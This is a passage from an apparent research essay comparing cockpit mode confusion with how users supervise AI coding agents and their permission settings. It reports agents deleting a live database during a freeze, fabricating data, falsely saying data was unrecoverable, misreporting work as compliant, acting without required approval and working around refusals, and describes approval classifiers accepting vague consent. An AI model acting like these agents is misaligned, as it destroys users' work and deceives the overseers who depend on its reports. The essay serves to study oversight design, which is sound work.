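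During the code and action freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. When Lemkin asked whether it had done so without permission, the agent said yes, called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said that it had "panicked". Lemkin said the agent had also fabricated reports and user data, according to SFist. Like the apology from Yue's agent, this agent's explanation of its motives is generated text and is not evidence of why it ran the command.

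The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* says he seemed to believe this, although Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and that a backup could restore the whole project with one click. Replit did recover the data. Masad also acknowledged a problem with the agent making changes during a freeze.

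Lemkin probably expected the agent to obey more often than it did, or at least not to do anything so destructive. That is a misjudgement of reliability rather than mode confusion, although he, the agent and the press all spoke of the freeze as though it were a state of the machine. In a post of 18 July, which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces, he wrote that he had gone back to Replit eagerly the day before, "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". Someone who had seen the freeze fail several times can hardly have thought that software enforced it. He later complained that Replit "ignores all orders", which is how people talk about a bad employee.

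His belief about recovery is the clearer error about the machine's state. A real control could undo the deletion, and the documentation described it, but he relied on what the agent told him.

### The agent's word as a display

When a user types a rule, an agent usually replies with something like "Understood, I will not run anything." This reply is the nearest thing the user has to a cockpit's mode annunciation. The label on a pilot's display comes from the system flying the aircraft, so it is normally accurate, even if the pilot misses or misunderstands it. In the 747 study, the researchers had to plant the false labels. The model, however, writes its reply because the user typed an instruction, and it could write the same reply whether the permission setting was open or set to ask, so the user can't tell from the reply which setting is active.

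An agent's reply to an instruction is weak evidence of what it will do next. In McMillan's experiment, agents that explicitly acknowledged the instruction followed it somewhat more often than the others. But one Cursor user's agent acknowledged "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then ran commands within minutes.

The coding logs contain many statements of this kind that turned out to be false. Tang and colleagues also recorded a violated constraint in 27.56 per cent of the episodes in which an agent misreported its work, or about 1,000 episodes. In these, the agent typically reported that it had met a condition the developer had set when it had not. In another episode, an agent changed the configuration of a cloud login system in a way that destroyed user data. After nearly causing the same deletion a second time, it wrote, "I need to STOP touching the User Pool configuration entirely." Writing this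 did not block the agent from making further changes, though the capitals make it sound as if it did.

Agents also misdescribe their own settings, which a mode annunciation is supposed to report. In 3.1 per cent of the Reddit accounts, the agent was wrong about its tools. One told its user that it could not email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. Wang and colleagues include the case of a Snapchat chatbot that denied having access to a user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's.

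Asking the agent whether the rule still applies is a poor test, for a reason that doesn't arise in the cockpit. If compaction has removed the rule, the question puts it back, because the user has to mention the rule to ask about it. The agent will probably say yes, and may well follow the rule for a while afterwards, but the answer doesn't show whether it was following the rule during the previous hour. This follows from how the context window works, but no study appears to have tested it.

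No one has also measured how many users treat an agent's agreement as if it were a status display. Lemkin's belief that his data was gone is one case. Some participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did something similar when they asked the agent to check code it had written.

### Do users notice when a rule stops working?

Prediction 2 was that users do not notice, because nothing displays the rule's status. The coding experiment supports the general idea. Its participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects, even though they did at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 tasks. Often the extra check, such as rerunning the supplied example, was too general to reveal the defect. In 35 tasks, participants produced a result or found something in the code that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

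A user who judges an agent by its results can easily miss a broken rule. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker. The agent needed permission for certain steps, such as the patient's consent before sending records to a clinic. In 921 of the 1,974 runs, the agent achieved everything the patient needed. In 254 of those 921, or 28 per cent, it had broken a procedural rule, and in 164 it had lacked a necessary permission. Some of these failures may be due to missing information rather than disobedience, because the running case file that the agents worked from did not list the permission rules.

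Rules about manner are even harder to check. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, compared 17,930 turns of conversation with a career-advice chatbot against the instructions its designers had written for it. The chatbot kept to its limit on reply length. The designers had also told it not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. Nothing in the conversations signalled that it was breaking these rules. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Its users had not written the rules and so had no reason to look for violations, which makes the result better evidence about designers than about users.

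Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced agent users descriptions of their 23 kinds of failure and asked how serious and how noticeable each was. Users tended to rate the more serious failures, such as bypassing a security control or taking a major step without asking, as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability). These ratings are opinions about noticing, and users cannot report failures they never noticed.

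The prediction concerns the interval before a developer notices the agent's change, so it is consistent with the thousands of noticed violations in the logs. A developer who objects after the agent has changed a file has noticed the change, which is also how pilots usually discover a wrong mode. The evidence supports the claim that people miss broken rules when nothing obvious goes wrong. There is no evidence on whether they notice a rule dropping out of the context window, because nobody has interrupted users mid-session to ask.

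### Do failures cluster where the rule was lost?

Prediction 3 was that failures cluster at transitions the user cannot see, such as compaction or the start of a new session. At first reading, the session logs count against this. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30 per cent of the episodes to lost context, and 36.49 per cent to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Such failures accounted for nearly three quarters of the constraint violations.

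But the method would tend to hide failures caused by compaction. The language model that assigned the causes had the full session log, including every user message. If a developer typed a rule in the third message and the agent broke it in the fortieth, the failure would look like disobedience, even if the agent's model had been working from a summary that no longer contained the rule. Judging causes was also among the least reliable parts of the study, since the language model matched the experts' verdict only 72 per cent of the time. And many sessions may have been too short for compaction, because the typical session had three user messages in a code editor and five in Claude Code.

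The other sources are no better for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues limited each run to five minutes and note that their tasks do not represent long jobs. Published incidents include Yue's, which she attributed to compaction, but also Lemkin's, in which the agent repeatedly ignored freezes.

The available evidence does not show that violations cluster after compaction, and it suggests that agents mostly break rules they can still read. That would fit McMillan's finding that compliance declines within a session. Comparing violations before and after compaction would require the harness's record of each compaction, which none of these studies used.

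### What surprised users do first

Prediction 4 was that surprised users repeat the instruction more forcefully before they check settings or cut off access. Some users did repeat themselves more forcefully. For example, the developer whose login system lost its data responded in capitals, with a lot of swearing, when the agent was about to delete the data again. The developer later reverted the code and gave the agent another stated rule, which was to stop implementing changes and only plan a recovery.

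A study by Baumann and others, cited by Tang and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Users pushed back against the agent's output in 41 per cent of turns but interrupted the agent mid-task in only 5 per cent of interactions. Most of the objections, though, were probably about ordinary mistakes in the code, which are no reason to stop the agent.

Mittal and colleagues asked participants what they had done after a failure, or what they would do. Among those who had experienced the failure, the most common long-term remedy was to change the instructions, at 36 per cent of the remedies they described. People who had only imagined the failure were more inclined to suggest changing the agent's permissions. This difference is relevant to the prediction because it suggests that people who have experienced a real failure still turn to instructions, even if permissions seem the obvious fix to others.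 But when the agent had exceeded its authority, participants did tend to propose permission changes. Some acted before they wrote anything. One described inspecting every change the agent had made, discarding them all, and only later writing stricter limits into the instructions.

The evidence therefore supports the prediction only weakly, and mostly for long-term habits. Data on the order in which surprised users act is missing. Chat logs are also biased towards the prediction, because they record every angry message but not when a user opens the settings menu or closes the laptop. Little follows from Tang and colleagues' finding that 91.49 per cent of the visible fixes came after the developer objected, because their collection included only episodes in which somebody objected.

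### Does better compliance mean less watching?

Prediction 6 was that users watch less closely as agents comply more reliably, so they catch the remaining failures later. None of these studies measured how long users took to discover a broken rule, so none tested whether they took longer with agents that complied more often.

Some evidence hints that experiencing a failure may do little to make users more careful. In the coding experiment, a visible failure seemed to make participants more careful for only one task. In the Babysitting study, people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only read about it, and were more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues connect this to a known tendency to give less weight to risks learned from experience. The response could also be realistic, since most failures do little harm. Neither explanation shows how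 closely these people were watching.

The clearest case in Wang and colleagues' collection involves a car rather than a language model. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it died when the car drove under a truck. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

Lemkin's experience suggests that reliability does not fully explain why people leave agents unsupervised. He knew that his agent ignored freezes, and he still told it to freeze, left, and came back to find the database gone. People also leave agents alone because they use them to free up time for other things. If that is the main reason, users will discover failures late however obedient the agent is, and better compliance will only reduce the number of failures.

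The data to test Prediction 6 probably exist. Meta's engineers used two models whose rates of failing to follow instructions differed by more than five percentage points. If the prediction is right, engineers using the model that failed less often should have taken longer, on average, to object after a failure. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that they gave that model longer and harder jobs.

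## Which remedies from aviation work for agents?

Since the 1990s, manufacturers, airlines and regulators have tried six main remedies for mode confusion: clearer displays, fewer modes, training, spoken call-outs of mode changes, consent before the automation acts, and hard limits. Researchers have tested only some of these in controlled experiments, usually with a few dozen pilots. The evidence on agents is newer and is mostly about consent.

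### Displays that name the behaviour

A conventional mode label names the autopilot's method, and the pilot has to work out what the aircraft will do. On the MD-11 airliner, the labels "PITCH" and "IDLE" could appear together for more than three different behaviours. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) describes two of them. If the aircraft has flown past the point where it should have started down, the automation descends fast to get back to the planned path. If the planned path is too steep, the automation holds its speed until the path flattens out. The display differed between these two cases only in the target speed.

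The researchers replaced the two labels with one that named the behaviour, such as "LATE DESCENT" or "DESCENT OVERSPEED". They had 27 MD-11 pilots fly a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. One group used the ordinary display. A second group used the same display but had taken a laptop course on vertical navigation, lasting up to two hours, the night before. A third group took the course and used the new display. At eight points they stopped the simulator and asked the pilots, among other things, what the mode display would show after the next event.

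The pilots with the ordinary display scored 79 per cent on these predictions, those who had also taken the course scored 86 per cent, and those with the new display scored 91 per cent. The new-display group did significantly better than either of the others, but the difference between the other two could be due to chance.

The new-display group also had an easier test, because its pilots chose one plain label while the others chose two technical ones. No group had the new display without the course, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the display and the course. But the new-display pilots had flown the MD-11 for an average of only 604 hours, compared with 1,672 for the pilots with neither aid, which should have lowered their scores. The scores do not measure whether pilots would have noticed a mode change without a researcher asking about it.

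The equivalent change is easy to make for agents. Claude Code's status bar shows "auto mode on", which names a method. A label describing behaviour might read "will delete project files after an automated check, without asking you". The harness could generate this label from its own settings. It could not generate an equally firm label for a rule the user types, because the model may not follow it.

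### What the certification rules require

After the Nagoya crash and other accidents, the US Federal Aviation Administration began studying how crews interact with automation (FAA, 1996). Until new standards arrived, the industry relied mainly on policies, procedures and training, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). The United States completed its new airworthiness standard for flight guidance systems in 2006.

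The standard, section 25.1329 of the federal aviation regulations, requires manufacturers to design controls, indications and alerts to minimise crew errors and confusion about what the system is doing. The display must show the current mode, any armed modes, and any transitions and reversions (automatic changes to a fallback mode). The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. The autopilot also must not create a potential hazard when the crew push against it on the controls, as the first officer did at Nagoya. A broader rule followed in 2013, requiring cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously.

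The clause about selector switches applies well to agents. A switch's position shows what someone asked for, but the system may be doing something else, as it was on Korean Air Lines 007 if the crew turned the switch too late. A rule typed in the chat history likewise shows only what the user asked for. To meet this standard, a harness would have to display the state it was applying, and the user's own message would not count as that display.

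It is hard to say how much the standard has helped. It applies to new designs, while older aircraft fly for decades. The 777 in the Asiana accident, for example, was a type certified in 1995. Fatal accidents are also too rare for a simple comparison of the years before and after 2006.

### Fewer and simpler modes

The FAA's *Recommendation 16-3*, a 2016 document by an advisory committee of airline training experts, blames manufacturers for making the crew's task harder by including many modes that interact in complex ways. The committee wanted better designs but expected even minor improvements to take a long time, so it concentrated on how crews could cope with existing aircraft. Airlines can tell pilots not to use certain modes, but that doesn't stop the automatic mode changes. Apart from the redesigned interfaces in Mumaw's review, there is little direct evidence that fewer modes would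 reduce errors.

Agent companies can change their modes with a software update, so cost is less of an obstacle. But a company may simplify the menu without simplifying how the agent behaves. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 for their review *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes acted without asking. In one case it created an email draft, and the browser's log showed that the request carried a tag marking approval as unnecessary. When the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt.

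A user who read that label in the obvious way would have been wrong about the mode and could not have corrected the mistake from the menu. The other four agents were set up differently.

| Agent | How it handled permissions in the test |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Asked under "Needs approval", but sometimes let a model approve without notifying the user |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to a folder, after which the user could not revoke it inside the app |
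| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that a permission covered, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser, and opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Asked by default, with a switch that handed approvals for the whole session to a model |

Michael and Roesner could not see inside these products, and companies may have changed them since. Codex came closest to what a pilot would want, because its automated reviewer had a visible switch that was off by default. But learning what "asking" meant in one of these agents would have taught a user little about what it meant in the others.

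Claude Code's auto mode has a similar complication. Many users have added broad allow rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program. Anthropic explains that auto mode suspends these rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. The settings file stays the same, and the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. This makes auto mode safer, but someone who checks the settings file to see what the agent may do can get the wrong answer.

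### Training and call-outs

Mumaw's (2000) slides on gaps in pilots' knowledge describe pilots who learn a limited set of procedures but lack a framework for reasoning about how the system behaves. The MD-11 course was an attempt to supply one. Pilots liked it, but it did not produce a significant improvement on its own. With about nine pilots per group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The advisory committee wanted airlines to go further and use simulators to train pilots on unexpected mode changes until they could anticipate and react to them.

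Explaining to users how the system works is another obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is discouraging. In an experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who learned how a writing assistant worked understood it better but produced letters with more errors. Practice with failures might do better. A product could give new users a folder of copied files, let them type a rule, fill the context window until compaction removed the rule, and then let the agent delete a file. Users would see that a rule can stop working, which they can't learn while the agent keeps obeying it. This is untested, and people trying an agent for an hour would probably skip the exercise.

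Airbus and Boeing both recommend that crews announce mode changes aloud, but leave the procedure to each airline. The FAA committee called the research on this practice mixed. In trials, crews who announced every change were more aware of the modes. In ordinary flying, crews often missed the calls or deliberately left them out when busy, particularly near airports. Some airlines tried to require an exchange between the two pilots at every change, then dropped or scaled back the requirement. Others now require a call only for unexpected changes and for critical phases such as a go-around. The committee added that a call helps only if the pilot thinks about it rather than reciting the label by rote.

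An agent's user has no second pilot to call out mode changes, but the software could do it. A notice that "your rule about deletions is no longer in the conversation" would be more useful than the agent's regular assurances, provided the harness writes it, since a notice from the model would just be more generated text. The airlines' experience suggests announcing only changes that loosen a limit, because users would soon scroll past a message for every change. One developer used a special form of address to detect lost rules, which was a weaker version of such a notice.

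### Consent before the automation acts

Designers can have the automation propose each action and wait for approval, instead of telling operators what it is doing. Researchers call this management by consent, and most people want it when they type "ask me before you delete anything".

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested management by consent, in which automation needs the operator's approval before it acts, with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents under instructions from air traffic control, and each descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction combined incompatible goals. In others, the automation was about to carry out a sound instruction in the wrong way. Pilots could refuse the proposed action, but they often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure. They were worst at detecting the automation's own errors,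 particularly when it was going to do more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what the system would do.

Consent also requires the automation to ask. The 757's automation had to ask, but an agent without an enforced setting decides when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios in which an agent might need permission. Each model first judged a proposed action and then had to do the task with simulated tools. All ten asked less often when acting than when judging. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent.

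When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models that Pochampally tested followed it almost perfectly, with balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on each kind of case) between 97.3 and 100 per cent. So an explicit rule works far better than relying on the agent to guess when to ask. But these tests were short, unlike the long sessions in which McMillan saw compliance decline.

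### Where the 93 per cent figure comes from

People who doubt the value of approval prompts often quote Anthropic's figure that users approve 93 per cent of them. The figure comes from one sentence in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article in circulation by late March 2026. It doesn't include the number of users, the period covered or the counting method. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent, again without describing how it had counted.

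Neither figure proves that users are careless. If 95 of every 100 prompts are for harmless commands, a careful reader will approve 95 per cent of them. To show that users aren't reading the prompts, one has to know how many of the approved actions were dangerous.

Anthropic tried to measure this with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent among testers who had seen 50 or more prompts. The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

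This is much better evidence of habit than the approval rate, though the testers were working in an artificial environment where an accident would have no consequences for them. Anthropic was also testing its own product shortly before making it the default. Still, indifference doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, since an indifferent tester should be equally careless from the start. Parasuraman's work on monitoring would also predict this decline.

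Users do examine some of what they are asked to approve. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language and appears once, while a permission request shows one command and may be one of dozens that day. Users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as poor quality.

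Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

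The classifier let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of those cases it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, after a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the agent overwrote the project's shared history. Anthropic writes that the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" and does not check whether the approval covers the damage the action could do. A user's message can therefore loosen the limits on an agent as well as tighten them.

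### Rules that users set in advance

People who get tired of approving each action could instead make the decisions once, beforehand. Yan tested this in the experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. The agent they supervised attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the assigned task required. The other seven went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

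One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the participant. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The third group blocked about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 60 per cent in the first group and 54 per cent in the second. After adjustment, the third group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the first and 14.5 points less than the second.

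The second difference is less secure because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons Yan made. It also does not show that automated review is better at blocking, because the model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who did all the blocking in that group too.

The rules failed because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which left the decision to participants later, and participants then usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically. When asked, rule-setters approved 67 per cent of overreaching actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that had to decide on every action and 46 per cent in the group with the reviewer.

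Part of this gap could arise because cautious people who chose "never" saw no prompt for that kind of action, which left the more permissive to answer. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because even if the rule-setters had refused every overreaching action they were not prompted about, their approval rate would have been 54 per cent (133 out of 245). Perhaps people who have set a rule feel that they have already been careful. Yan's data cannot show this, although participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

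Every action in the simulated day that touched private information was an overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate. Only ten of the 35 rule-setters chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because participants could not have known which actions would come up, but it protected them poorly.

The first group refused 60 per cent of the overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, in plain language, and more than a third of them were overreaches, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. People are generally worse at catching rare events, and a technical command is harder to judge than "read your private messages". Real use of an agent is more like Anthropic's test. Yan's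 simulation also involved no real money or files, and the last participants recruited were all placed in the rule-setting group, though the result was similar without them.

For someone who types "ask me before you delete anything", a real approval setting would therefore clear up the confusion about the mode, but it might not save the files. The agent would ask, as the user expected, and the user might well approve the deletion. The setting would still have helped Summer Yue, who saw what was wrong and needed a way to refuse.

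Better approval prompts might help. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach, which would have helped the Codex user whose refusals the agent worked around. They also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat them as stable preferences. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, the software could propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. This conflicts with the warning about fatigue if users confirm the rule as absent-mindedly as they approved the actions.

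### Hard limits at Airbus and Boeing

Airbus and Boeing made different choices about whether the pilot or the computer has the final say. On the A320 and later Airbus models, the flight computers normally prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or stalling, however far the pilot moves the stick. On the Boeing 777, the control wheel resists banking beyond 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can go further. Airbus's design lets a pilot in an emergency pull back fully without having to judge where the stall begins, while Boeing's lets the pilot exceed a limit when that is the least bad choice.

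It is hard to tell from accident rates which is better, because the two companies' aircraft differ in many other ways. But a hard limit depends on the computer having correct information. In 2008 an Airbus A330 flying off Western Australia pitched down twice because its flight computers responded to false readings of the angle at which the wing met the air, injuring more than 100 people.

Hard limits can also depend on a mode. When an Airbus loses reliable speed readings, its computers switch to a mode without full stall protection. This happened to Air France 447, which stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009. Hard limits also don't prevent errors within the permitted range, such as when the A320 at Strasbourg descended four times too fast.

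An agent's hard limits are deny rules, sandboxes and restricted credentials. The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an Airbus limit restrains the pilot, while these restrain the agent. The case for letting the operator override a limit applies to the user, who may have a good reason to do something the designers thought dangerous, but not to the agent.

Claude Code's auto mode has both kinds of limit. Users can lift most blocks by naming the action in a message, which resembles Boeing's soft limits. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and Anthropic says users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This resembles Airbus's hard limits, but a model applies it and could misjudge a case, whereas a deny rule compares text mechanically.

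In Yan's experiment, "never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered. They also stopped 11 actions that the task required, because they allowed no exceptions. A "never" rule also has to cover the right actions. Yan built a separate prototype in which a language model sorted an agent's tools into categories such as deleting or spending, so that one plain-language rule could apply to a whole category. In a simulation on 120 tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category. Users did not rely on this prototype in the experiment, and Yan considers it too unreliable to serve as a security boundary on its own.

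Michael and Roesner looked for systems that demand little work from users, state policies in a mathematically precise form, and enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. None of the 21 research proposals they compared met all three criteria, though twelve met the last. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. If users could not revise a strict limit, they would soon go back to typing out rules.

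### A display of which limits are enforced

The remedies so far don't give users a single place to see which of the limits in force are settings and which are typed rules. Applying the lesson of the MD-11 display, an agent could list each limit with what would happen if the agent tried to break it now. An invented example follows.

| Limit | Where it comes from | If the agent tries it now |
|---|---|---|
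| Delete project files | Ask rule in the settings | The software asks you first |
| "Do not change the report" | Your message, still in the conversation | The agent will probably hold back, but nothing would stop it |
| "Only use the test server" | Your message, dropped at the last compaction | Nothing would stop it |
| Send email | The agent has no email access | The attempt fails |

It is unclear whether anyone has built such a display. Michael and Roesner sorted systems by how they specify and enforce policies, but did not compare whether users can tell an enforced limit from a stated one. Some existing tools provide parts of it. Codex's switch for automated review shows the state of one setting. The ZORO add-on shows typed rules and their history, but not whether software would stop a violation.

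The harness could fill in most of the table reliably, since it has access to its permission rules and can check whether the user's exact words are still in the context window. The middle rows are harder. After compaction, the summary might include "user prefers caution with the report", and the harness would need a model to decide whether the rule had survived. A model would also have to identify the rules in the conversation. If it missed one, that rule would not appear in the table, and the user might think the display was faulty or, worse, not notice.

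The display could create new confusions. Someone might read "still in the conversation" as "in force", which is the original mistake, now backed by an official-looking label. An entry for an ask rule might suggest that files are safe, although a program could still overwrite them. The list would also have to change with the mode. Otherwise it would mislead people the way the settings file does when it shows broad allow rules that auto mode sets aside. And if the list were nearly always accurate, people would watch it instead of checking the agent's work, or stop looking at either. Pilots miss many mode changes even though a green box appears around each new label.

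An experiment modeled on the MD-11 study could test whether the benefit would outweigh these problems. Researchers could pause a session at several points, including just after compaction, and ask users what would happen if the agent tried to delete a particular file. One group would have an ordinary chat, one a short course, one the display, and one both the course and the display. The MD-11 study had no group with only the display, and that group matters more here because most agent users will never take a course. Researchers should also let a session run without pauses or questions, have the agent break a rule, and record how long each group takes to notice.
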